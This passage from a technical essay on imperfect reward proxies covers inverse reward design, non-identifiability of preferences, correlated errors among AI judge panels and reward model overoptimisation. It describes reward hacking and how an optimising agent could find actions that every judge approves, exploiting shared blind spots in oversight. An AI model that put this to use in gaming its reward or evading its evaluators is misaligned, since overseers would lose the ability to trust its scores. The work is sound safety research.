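An agent could work out part of this inequality without seeing the true utility. The mutual information between the proxy and U can't exceed the number of bits in the designer's message. An agent that built its proxy from 100,000 choices between pairs of answers knows that those choices gave it at most 100,000 bits.

The count is less clear for a reward model built on a language model, because the language model's training text also contains a great deal about what people value. If that text counts as part of the message, the message is enormous. If it counts as background knowledge, the agent starts with a prior in which similar outcomes have similar rewards, and the theorem's independence assumption no longer holds.

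The agent can't calculate the number of bits it needs in the same way. It could estimate attainability from what it knows about possible environments, but b and any division of outcomes into groups depend on how the true reward varies across outcomes. A proxy that gives similar scores to similar outcomes is no evidence that the true reward does. The proxy may be smooth because a smooth function was easy for the designer to write, or because the reward model tends to learn smooth functions. If the agent accepted the theorem's assumptions anyway and found that its message was too short, it would expect to do better by following an uninformed policy than by maximising V.

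## Treating the proxy as evidence of what its designer meant

A designer usually tries out a proxy, or at least imagines the behaviour it will cause, and keeps it if the behaviour looks right. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that assumes its designer chose V because V led to good behaviour in the environments she had in mind. The agent works backwards from her choice to a probability distribution over U.

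In their example, an engineer named Alice programs a robot to reach a target. She expects the terrain to be dirt paths and grass lawns, and wants the robot to stay off the grass where possible. Her proxy works well on maps of dirt and grass, but the robot is then used in a place that also has lava, which Alice never considered.

### How a choice counts as evidence

Each utility function in the paper is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of squares of each terrain that the robot crosses. The agent knows the features but not the weights that U gives them. Let π_V be the policy that an agent with the proxy V follows in the design environment. The agent then assumes that Alice picks V with probability

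P(V | U) = exp(β × U(π_V)) / Z(U).

A proxy is more likely to be her choice if it produces behaviour with a high true utility. The parameter β describes how carefully she chooses. If β is 0, she picks a proxy at random, and if β is very large, she nearly always picks one of the best available. Bayes' rule turns this around:

P(U | V) ∝ P(U) × exp(β × U(π_V)) / Z(U).

Suppose Alice's map has two routes to the target, one over six squares of dirt and one over four squares of grass. Half of the proxies she could write lead the robot over the dirt and half lead it over the grass. She writes one that leads it over the dirt. One candidate for U gives each square of dirt −1 and each square of grass −2, so the dirt route is worth −6 and the grass route −8. Another candidate gives every square −1, so the routes are worth −6 and −4. With β = 1, the probability that she would write a proxy that leads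 over the dirt is 0.88 under the first candidate and 0.12 under the second. If the two candidates were equally likely beforehand, the first is now 7.4 times as likely as the second. With β = 0.1 it would be 1.2 times as likely, and with β = 5 about 22,000 times.

The term Z(U) sums exp(β × U(π)) over the policies that all the possible proxies would have produced. Without it, a candidate that added 100 to the value of every route would look far more likely than the rest, although it doesn't explain why Alice preferred one proxy to another. Z(U) is hard to compute because the agent has to solve a planning problem for each possible proxy, and there may be infinitely many. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two shortcuts. One sums over a random sample of proxies. The other treats the behaviour that the proxy produces as if Alice had demonstrated it β times, then applies inverse reinforcement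 learning, a family of methods that infer a reward function from behaviour.

### Terrain the designer never saw

Neither route on Alice's map crosses lava, so every calculation above multiplies the weight on lava by zero. Candidates that make lava disastrous, harmless or wonderful all explain her choice equally well. The agent therefore learns something about grass but nothing about lava, whatever weight the proxy gives lava.

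Now suppose the robot can reach the target over six squares of dirt, or by a shortcut over two squares of dirt and one of lava. The proxy gives lava a weight of 0, so V is −6 for the dirt route and −2 for the shortcut. The agent is sure that dirt is worth −1 a square, and it thinks three weights for lava are equally likely:

| True weight on lava | U of the shortcut | Error e of the shortcut | U of the dirt route |
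|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −12 | +10 | −6 |
| 0 | −2 | 0 | −6 |
| +10 | 8 | −10 | −6 |

The agent now has an estimate of where its proxy is unreliable. The error on the dirt route is zero in every row, while the error on the shortcut could be 10 in either direction. The prior alone determines the size of that range, because Alice's choice gives no information about it.

An agent that maximises expected utility would still drive over the lava, because the errors cancel, as in Armstrong's symmetric prior, and the shortcut is worth −2 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use a cautious planner. It samples candidate utility functions from P(U | V) and scores each plan by its worst result under any of them, the kind of rule Armstrong argued against. The shortcut scores −12 and the dirt route −6, so the robot goes around the lava.

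### What to compare the worst case with

The worst-case planner's choice depends on which route is set to score zero. Subtracting the features of one fixed route from every route doesn't change the choice of an agent that maximises expected utility, but it can change a worst-case planner's. If the shortcut is the reference, it scores 0 under every candidate. The dirt route has four more squares of dirt and one fewer of lava, so it scores 6, −4 or −14, depending on the weight given to lava. Its worst case is −14, under the candidate that values lava most, so the robot drives through the lava. If the dirt route is the reference instead, it scores 0 and the shortcut's worst case is −6, so the robot goes around.

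Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three references: the robot's starting state, the average features of the behaviour that V produced in the design environment, and a measure of the overall reward available. The average features did best in their tests. They think this is because the test maps resembled the design maps, and they expect the best reference to depend on the situation.

They also compared taking the worst case over a whole route with taking it separately at each step. The second method is more pessimistic, because a different candidate can supply the worst value for each square. It was also much more reliable, because a limited sample will probably include a candidate that makes lava bad, but may not include one that makes every dangerous terrain bad at once.

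### Tests in a simulated world

The experiments took place in a grid world called Lavaland. The design maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test maps were 5 per cent lava, 66.5 per cent dirt and 28.5 per cent grass. The experiments covered four versions of the task and measured the fraction of runs in which the robot touched lava.

- In the first, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava.
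- In the second, it had two sensors that always agreed on the design maps. On the test maps, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other.
- In the third, the robot received 50 numbers for each square, whose distribution depended on the terrain. The designer fitted a linear proxy to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target.
- In the fourth, the designer trained a classifier to label squares as dirt, grass or target, and defined the proxy on the labels.

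An agent using inverse reward design touched lava less often than one that maximised V directly, though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show the fractions only as bars, without exact figures. The third version went about as well as the first two, even though nothing in the agent's input stood for lava. The fourth was much harder for every method. The classifier had to give lava one of its three labels, so there was a good chance that it would label at least one square of lava as a target. The agent also had to use a linear function of the raw numbers to explain behaviour that was based on labels.

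These results show that the method can keep a robot away from unfamiliar terrain. They are weaker evidence that it correctly infers what a designer meant, because no person designed any of the proxies. In the first two versions, the experimenters drew them at random. The measure also can't distinguish sensible from excessive caution, since a robot that never moved would rarely touch lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their planner would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava. They expect the agent will need to use its uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer.

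### What the agent has to know already

The agent needs the right features. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a weighted sum of features as a common simplification that keeps this kind of inference manageable. This again relies on the realizability assumption, here that some weighted sum comes close to U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that sees terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue. There may be no set of weights on those colours that correctly rewards dirt and penalises lava. The robot must also be able to tell lava from other terrain. If its sensors reported lava as dirt, the agent would be wrongly confident about the shortcut.

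The agent must also know which environments the designer considered. Suppose it mistakenly believes that the lava shortcut was on Alice's map, and that she saw her proxy send the robot across it and was satisfied. It then treats her oversight as approval. With β = 1 and half of the possible proxies sending the robot across the lava and half around it, the probability that lava is worth −10 falls from one in three to about one in 800. Designers can overlook less by covering more environments. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), they write a separate proxy for each of several environments, and the method combines the proxies as separate observations of the same U.

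Finally, the agent needs the right model of the designer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume one simple pattern of errors and leave systematically biased designers to future work. The formula also assumes that β is positive. If β were −1, Alice would tend to choose proxies that lead to bad behaviour, and the candidate that was 7.4 times as likely as its rival would become 7.4 times less likely. Alice's choice doesn't rule out this value, although nobody would set β to it.

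### Why behaviour does not determine a reward

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy and has to infer both parts from it.

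Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy, because for any policy there is a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs that policy. This is true even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so watching for longer doesn't help. Drawing on an earlier theorem, they add that an agent that can't rule out any reward function has no safe policy. Whatever it does, some reward function makes its shortfall at least half the largest possible.

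Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a pair, and show that some absurd pairs are among the simplest. In one such pair, the reward function gives 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This pair reproduces the person's policy exactly. If Alice writes a proxy that ignores lava and then shouts when the robot melts, the pair implies that she wanted to write that proxy and then wanted to shout, so she made no mistake.

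The absurd pair is simple because describing it takes little more than describing the policy. Suppose the shortest program for a sensible account of Alice, with her real goals and biases, is a million bits long. The code that gets her policy by running her planner on her reward function might add 100 bits, and the code that wraps that policy in the absurd pair might add another 100. The absurd pair therefore needs at most about 1,000,200 bits, and could need far fewer.

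If a person pursues R with some planner, the same behaviour also fits someone who pursues −R with a planner that gets everything backwards. The second description is hardly any longer, so simplicity barely distinguishes a person's goals from their exact opposite. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the paper, points out that data never change the relative probability of two theories that make the same predictions. This is harmless if one only wants predictions, but an agent that acts on R behaves very differently from one that acts on −R.

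Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture but do not prove that the sensible account is considerably more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is. In one study, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and may change their minds when someone argues with them. The whole argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible account has a one-character name.

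### Models of behaviour that are slightly wrong

In practice, researchers choose a planner and hope it is nearly right. The exponential formula is still a standard choice, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses it for several kinds of human feedback. Someone who follows this formula is called Boltzmann-rational. They are more likely to choose better actions, and β determines how much more likely.

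*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows which mistakes in such a model are harmless. If the learner assumes Boltzmann rationality with the wrong β, it still ranks all policies correctly. If the person follows some other rule under which the best action is always the most likely one, the learner still identifies the best policies but may rank the others incorrectly. A learner that assumes people always choose optimally can't tolerate any mistake in its model.

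A wrong β still matters for estimating the error, because e = V − U depends on the scale of U. A person's behaviour depends only on β times the reward, so a learner that assumes β = 1 when the person's β is 0.5 will infer rewards half as large as the real ones and underestimate how bad a bad outcome is.

Other small mistakes can change the ranking itself. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a learner with nearly the right discount rate, the rate at which later rewards lose value, isn't guaranteed to end up with nearly the right ranking. Skalse and Abate had supposed in 2022 that it would. They use a distance that is 0 for two reward functions that rank all policies the same way and 1 for exact opposites. However close the assumed discount rate is to the true one, the learner can't guarantee a distance below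 0.5 from the true reward function. The same holds for a slightly wrong model of how actions change the world.

The cause is a bonus that can't be detected from behaviour. Suppose the learner assumes that the person multiplies rewards by 0.99 for each step of delay. It can then add a bonus of 0.99 × 1,000 for entering some state and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. These cancel at that discount rate, so the learned reward fits the data equally well with or without them. If the true factor is 0.98, they no longer cancel, and each visit to the state is worth an extra 10, discounted to the time of entry. An agent that maximised the learned reward at the true rate might visit that state repeatedly.

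Errors in observing the behaviour can do similar damage. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 chooses between two actions whose values differ by 0.01. The person picks the better one 50.25 per cent of the time, so an observer who is off by half a percentage point may rank them the wrong way round. This mistake matters little if the difference is 0.01, but the same frequencies also fit a difference of 100 and a much more careless person, with a β of 0.0001.

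These are worst-case results, since a learner won't necessarily add enormous hidden bonuses. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible reward functions might help. Inverse reward design does this with a short list of features, but the restricted set must still contain the true reward function.

Recent work supports both sides. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a person who acts as if pursuing a reward function slightly different from the true one, and finds that the learned reward works in new environments about as well as the person does. This fits Skalse and Abate's own conditions, under which the Boltzmann model is robust to exactly those departures that amount to a small change in the reward. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what human mistakes look like. If Alice had overlooked lava that was on her map,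 she would have acted like someone who doesn't mind lava, whose reward is very different from hers.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) models this kind of oversight directly. It uses a separate β for each feature instead of one per person, and assigns a low value to features that the person probably wasn't attending to. The robot then asks for new demonstrations in which the person pays attention to those features. Someone still has to set the values, and the researchers tuned them on simulated feedback. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that even methods that allow for human error have assumed that a person's policy stays fixed, when in fact it changes as the person learns.

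*Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) examines two possible worlds whose rewards differ only in a few contexts, where feedback is unreliable. If each answer in those contexts favours the right world with probability 1/2 + ε, a majority vote over T answers is wrong with probability at most exp(−2Tε²). For ε = 0.1, about 230 answers reduce this bound to 1 per cent. But if only one context in a thousand is of this kind, an agent that asks at random needs about 230,000 questions to get them.

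### Assumptions that might be enough

Armstrong and Mindermann think the task may still be possible, because people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a small set of them, together with enough data, would be sufficient.

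Such an assumption might concern how a person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet with a very strong hand. She may want to win his money. Or she may have judged from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers, and want to flatter him by letting him win. The two goals are exact opposites here, but both lead her to call. Someone who could inspect her reasoning might see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, but they would still have to assume which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob.

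A weaker assumption is that people do better by their own standards than they would by acting at random. This excludes a person who wants nothing, and it excludes the reversed pair, because someone who wanted −R would be doing worse than random. It doesn't exclude the pair in which everything Alice does is what she wanted, so the agent must also assume that some of her actions were mistakes.

Even so, "better than random" is a single comparison between the true utilities of two policies, like the warning in Armstrong's first post, and it rules out only about half of a symmetric set of candidates. It is much more informative if it holds separately for many kinds of decision. If a person does better than chance in each of 20 unrelated kinds, only about one candidate in a million remains. Those decisions narrow down the weight on lava only if lava affected at least one of them, so the agent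 still has to ask about anything the designer has never faced.

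## Comparing several proxies when none can be checked

An agent can compare two proxies for the same true utility to estimate how much of the variation in their scores is error, if the proxies' errors are unrelated. Similarly, when scientists have no perfect instrument to check an ordinary one against, they measure the same things in two ways and see how well the results agree.

### Two proxies with separate errors

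Suppose V1 = U + e1 and V2 = U + e2. The covariance of the two scores, which measures how far they vary together, has four parts:

cov(V1, V2) = var(U) + cov(U, e1) + cov(U, e2) + cov(e1, e2).

If the true utility and the two errors are all independent of each other, the last three parts are zero and the covariance equals var(U). The agent can calculate this covariance by scoring many actions with both proxies.

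In the earlier example, the scores had a variance of 2, and the agent couldn't tell how much of it came from U and how much from error. If a second proxy also has a variance of 2, and its covariance with the first is 1, then var(U) is 1 and each error variance is 2 − 1 = 1. With normal distributions and a prior mean of 0, the expected utility given a single score of 4 is 2.

But suppose the two errors have a covariance of 0.5. Then var(U) is only 0.5, each error variance is 1.5, and an action that scores 4 has an expected utility of 1. The two scores have the same joint distribution as before, so the agent can't tell which case it is in by scoring more actions.

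An error common to both proxies behaves like true utility in a comparison. If s is the shared part of the error, both proxies measure U + s, and comparing them shows only how far each one is from that sum. In the nail factory, the second proxy could be the weight of the day's output divided by the weight of a nail. Its ordinary errors may well be independent of the first proxy's, since faulty scales have little to do with miscounts. But if the factory spends the day cutting wire into 5,000 pieces that each weigh as much as a nail, both proxies still equal 5,000, even though it made no nails.

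Adding more proxies of the same kind doesn't solve this. The table shows what an average score of 4 is worth in each case:

| Number of proxies | Expected U if errors are independent | Expected U if every pair of errors has covariance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Unlimited | 4.0 | 2.0 |

An agent that wrongly assumes independence is always too optimistic by a factor of two. With unlimited proxies, it is also certain of its answer, because the separate errors average out and it believes there are no other errors.

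Disagreement between two proxies gives the agent a lower bound on the larger of their errors, whether or not those errors are independent. V1 − V2 equals e1 − e2, so if one proxy scores an action 10 and the other scores it 4, at least one of them is off by 3 or more. Equal scores don't limit how large the errors can be, because both proxies could be off by the same amount.

### Three judges and their agreement rates

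Many judgements are yes-or-no answers rather than numbers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, considered patient records, where observers make mistakes and the true answer may be unknown. Their method starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority view. It estimates each observer's error rates as if that guess were right, uses those rates to revise the probability of each answer, and repeats until the estimates converge. The usual form of the model assumes conditional independence, meaning that, given the true answer, one observer's mistake doesn't change the chance of another's.

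With three judges, a simple case needs only algebra. Suppose that judge i is right with probability p_i, whether the true answer is yes or no, and let c_i = 2p_i − 1. This is 0 for a judge who guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if a_12 is the rate at which judges 1 and 2 agree,

2a_12 − 1 = c_1 × c_2.

The other two pairs give two more equations, and combining all three gives

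c_1² = (2a_12 − 1)(2a_13 − 1) / (2a_23 − 1).

Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74 per cent of items, judges 1 and 3 on 66 per cent, and judges 2 and 3 on 62 per cent. Then c_1² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so c_1 is either 0.8 or −0.8. If it is 0.8, the judges are right 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the time. If it is −0.8, they are right 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the time, and the agreement rates are the same. The agent has to assume that the judges beat chance. (Assuming it of one judge is enough here, because the equations then give the other two the same sign.)

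Two judges would not be enough, because one agreement rate cannot determine two unknown accuracies. For example, an agreement rate of 74 per cent fits accuracies of 90 and 80 per cent, but also 100 and 74 per cent. Two numerical proxies were enough earlier only because the agent knew that both measured U on the same scale.

*Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) extends the idea from counting mistakes to other measures of error, including ones that penalise a model for being confidently wrong. The method splits a model's input into three parts that are independent once the true label is fixed. It can then estimate the model's average error from unlabelled data alone, even on inputs very unlike those the model was trained on. The estimate needs more data when one of the labels is rare or when the parts carry little information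 about the label. The method also needs an equivalent of the "beats chance" assumption, because swapping the meanings of the labels 0 and 1 would leave the unlabelled data unchanged.

Steinhardt and Liang tested this on images of handwritten digits, using 10,000 test images at each level of distortion. The estimates stayed accurate as the distortion increased. But the researchers had guaranteed independence by building each image from three randomly chosen pictures of the same digit, taking every third pixel from each. They described the three-part assumption as the most restrictive aspect of their method and left open whether the method could work with partly dependent parts.

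To see what dependence can hide, suppose that a fifth of the items contain a trap that makes the wrong answer look right to every judge. Each judge still reports what the item appears to show as reliably as before:

| Judge | Accuracy with no traps | Accuracy with traps in 20% of items | Accuracy with traps in every item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 74% | 10% |
| 2 | 80% | 68% | 20% |
| 3 | 70% | 62% | 30% |

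All three columns produce the same agreement rates. A fourth judge would allow a partial test, because four accuracies would have to fit six agreement rates. The equations would usually be inconsistent if just two judges shared a mistake, but not if all four did. Similarly, *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) concludes that when AI judges score AI systems without true answers, the scores generally don't determine the ranking without assumptions about how the judges behave.

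### How often AI judges make the same mistake

Developers now routinely use language models to judge other models' answers, and often combine several judges in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. Researchers have tested this by comparing models on questions with known answers.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one covering 349 models and the other 71. On the smaller leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the larger one, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Some of this agreement may arise because certain wrong answers are more tempting, but whatever the cause, it is a problem for an agent that relies on the models' errors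 being independent. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer for each of 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. If n judges have an average error correlation of r, their average error varies as much as that of

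n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. For this panel the formula gives 2.2. However many similar judges one added, the figure could not exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, barely more often than the best single judge, at 71.8 per cent. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

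Even on items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 independent judges, so the shared errors are probably not just reasonable disagreements with the majority on ambiguous items. On a separate test of choosing the better of two answers, the panel was worth 2.0. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses AI judges to check labels for online shopping, similarly found an average error correlation of 0.36 among 21 combinations of model and prompt, making them worth about 2.6 independent votes.

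Newer models still appear to make correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each judge picked the better answer 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their error correlation was 0.56, and they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The three provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges, made by giving each of five smaller open models two prompts, had an error correlation of about 0.2 and provided as much evidence as 3 to 4 independent judges.

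The leading models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with the smaller models' errors, so mixing the two groups made the panel more independent. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right on 91.5 per cent of these pairs, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three leading models alone. Mixing the groups can still help when the aim is to estimate how wrong the judges are, because independence makes that easier.

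All of these studies measured error correlations by comparing the judges' votes with reference answers. An agent that sees only the votes can't do this. It can measure how often the judges agree, but it can't tell whether they agree because they are right or because they share a mistake.

### Allowing for shared mistakes

Some methods try to model the dependence between judges instead of assuming independence. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove that a rule that assumes independence can keep getting a fixed fraction of labels wrong no matter how many judges vote, even if each judge does better than chance.

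Suppose half the items should get a yes. On those items the judges tend to vote together: four times out of five, 95 per cent of them vote yes, and otherwise 95 per cent vote no. On the other items they vote independently, and 60 per cent vote no. Each judge is then right 77 per cent of the time when the answer is yes and 60 per cent when it is no. A rule that assumes the votes are always independent will treat a near-unanimous no as overwhelming evidence for no, even though only yes items produce near-unanimity. It gets 10 per cent of all items wrong, whether there are a hundred judges or a million. A rule that accounts for this pattern can answer yes to any near-unanimous vote and no to the rest, and it makes almost no mistakes.

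Balasubramanian and colleagues fitted models of such patterns to the unlabelled votes of six AI judges. Their best model was right 90 per cent of the time on whether a passage answered a question, compared with 82 per cent for a weighted majority vote that assumed independence. The scores were 79 and 72 per cent on whether a comment was toxic, and 68 and 61 per cent on whether a summary was correct.

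Kohli's results are less encouraging. Dawid and Skene's method did slightly worse than a simple majority vote on the main dataset, at 70.7 per cent. Weighting the judges by their error correlations, which requires true answers, closed about a fifth of the gap to independent voting on one dataset but did worse than a majority vote on another. The two studies used different judges and tasks, so both findings may be right. An agent without true answers would have trouble telling which finding applied to it.

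In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) look for several hidden factors behind the judges' scores. One is the quality of the answer, and the others, such as length or style, sway several judges at once. Across 12 benchmarks, their method reduced errors by up to 26.8 per cent compared with existing ways of combining scores.

The factors can be separated mathematically under certain conditions, but this doesn't identify which one is quality. Zhao and colleagues usually choose the one that accounts for the most shared variation, since quality should influence every judge while a bias may influence only some. If the answers were all about equally good but varied greatly in length, and every judge liked long answers, this rule could select length instead of quality. Zhao and colleagues also suggest using a small set of answers that people have rated instead, which gives the agent some access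 to the truth.

### Actions that every judge approves

The errors discussed so far are averages over ordinary items. An agent that optimises against a panel of judges looks for actions that all of them approve, and we can infer little about the errors on those actions from the average.

Suppose each of ten judges wrongly approves a bad action 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others. All ten will approve about one bad action in ten billion. Now suppose that one bad action in 10,000 fools every judge. The correlation between two judges' errors is still only about 0.001, and by the formula the panel is equivalent to 9.9 independent judges. But unanimous approval of a bad action is a million times as common as before, and nearly every case is due to the actions that fool every judge. An agent that tries 10,000 bad actions has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one that all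 ten judges approve.

Adding judges with the same blind spot would concentrate the remaining failures further in the trap, but would not make them rarer than one in 10,000. Rare, very large errors in a single proxy pose the same difficulty.

Real panels show a milder version of this problem even when no one is optimising against them. In Kohli's main test, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1 per cent. Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02 per cent. A measure of confidence that uses only the votes can't pick out those 29 items. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes that a common measure, the entropy of the votes, is zero for every unanimous panel, whether right or wrong.

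The average correlation can even move in the wrong direction. Hossain and colleagues kept the judges' votes fixed but reversed the reference answers on selected pairs, so that judges biased towards an answer's position were wrong on the same pairs.

With 20 per cent of the answers reversed, only 79 per cent of the decisions with strong agreement matched the reference. But the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel seemed equivalent to 6.0 independent judges instead of 3.4. This artificial test doesn't show how often such failures occur naturally.

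Choosing by a judge's scores also favours systems that make the same mistakes as the judge. A judge with no answer key will mark a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same one. Kim and colleagues found that this led judges to overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges mark answers from 39 models. The more a model's answers resembled the judge's own, the higher its score, even after allowing for the model's accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 per cent of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, against 67 per cent for Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51 per cent right against 41 per cent for the Qwen model.

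A panel of proxies helps only if its members don't all make the same mistake, which is doubtful for reward models trained on the same human judgements. Checking the panel on past behaviour may not show whether its members will share a mistake on new behaviour. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a judge's error rates can depend on the behaviour it scores, so rates measured on one agent don't generally carry over to another. It recommends correcting a judge's scores only where checked cases cover the new agent's behaviour, reporting a range of possible values elsewhere, and auditing a random sample of the new agent's actions. The audit needs someone who can recognise a bad action that every judge has approved.

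## Reward models learned from human comparisons

People can recognise many bad actions when they see them, and chatbot developers collect many such judgements. They show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict the choices. This kind of proxy gives an agent some evidence about the true utility. Developers can also hold back some of the comparisons and measure how often the reward model predicts them wrongly. But they need to know how wrong it will be about the answers of a policy trained to score highly, and those answers may be quite different from the ones people compared.

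### What a comparison reveals

Most of this work assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference in their true utility:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U(A) − U(B)))).

If the difference is 1, people choose the better answer 73 per cent of the time, and if it is 2, 88 per cent of the time. Developers fit V by finding the scores that make the observed choices most likely.

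Human comparisons carry information only about differences between answers to the same prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that adding a constant to every score for one prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged. This doesn't matter to an agent choosing among answers to that prompt, but it means the data never determine the error of a single score. We can infer the scale of U only because people are inconsistent. If everyone always chose the better answer, however slight its advantage, we could learn the order of the answers from the comparisons but not the distances between them.

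Accuracy on held-out comparisons is also hard to interpret. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, put agreement between human annotators at 60 to 75 per cent. If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, even a perfect reward model will match only 75 per cent of them. A reward model that scores 70 per cent could therefore be nearly perfect or quite poor, depending on how noisy the labels are.

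### A gold model in place of people

To measure the error directly, researchers need a true utility that they can compute. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, held back a tenth for testing, and trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy against a proxy while recording both the proxy and gold scores. The gold score serves as U, so e is known for every answer.

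They optimised in two ways. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy alone, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, which gives a KL divergence from the original policy of about log n − (n − 1)/n. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, and U is measured from the original policy's average, the curves that fitted best were

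U = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

U = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α describes the early gain and β the later decline, and both values differ between methods. In the best-of-n curve, U peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the peak would come at d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4, or about 150 samples. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using data from up to 1,000 samples and then tested it on up to 60,000, raising the maximum KL divergence from about 6 to about 10.

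The proxy score grew roughly in proportion to d, although no simple formula fitted it well. If V = ad, the error under best-of-n is

e = (a − α)d + βd².

Gao and colleagues attribute the first term to noise in the proxy, the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. They derive the shrinkage formula that Smith and Winkler's method gives for normal errors, and point out that under it U would never fall as V rises. They therefore attribute most of the second term to the extremal variant, in which the policy moves to answers unlike those in the training data.

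Larger proxies had a smaller β. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size. Collecting four times as much data helped, but going over the same data four times instead of once didn't. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. A KL penalty worked no better than stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues suspected this result depended on their settings.

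"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also tests whether two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons hold up equally well under optimisation, even if one is larger and the other was trained on more data. It finds weak evidence that they do, based on the gold score of the answer each model ranked best out of 1,000. So in this setting, where all the models had the same design and learned from the same kind of data, held-out error gave some information about how the later policy would perform.

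An agent that sees only V can't use these curves, because fitting α and β requires gold scores. A designer could ask people to judge answers at several distances, fit a curve to the results and extend it. Gao and colleagues warn that the curve might no longer hold once policies are capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. Their experiments also leave out any difference between the labels and what people really want, because the labels are correct by definition.

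Developers can use the curves to estimate how much fresh labels could help. Suppose they divide the training into k equal stages and train a new reward model on new comparisons before each one. If α and β stay the same and the stages' distances sum to d, the final score under reinforcement learning is βd log k higher than with a single stage. Four stages would add about 1.4βd. Gao and colleagues derived this result but did not test it.

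### How far a measured error carries over

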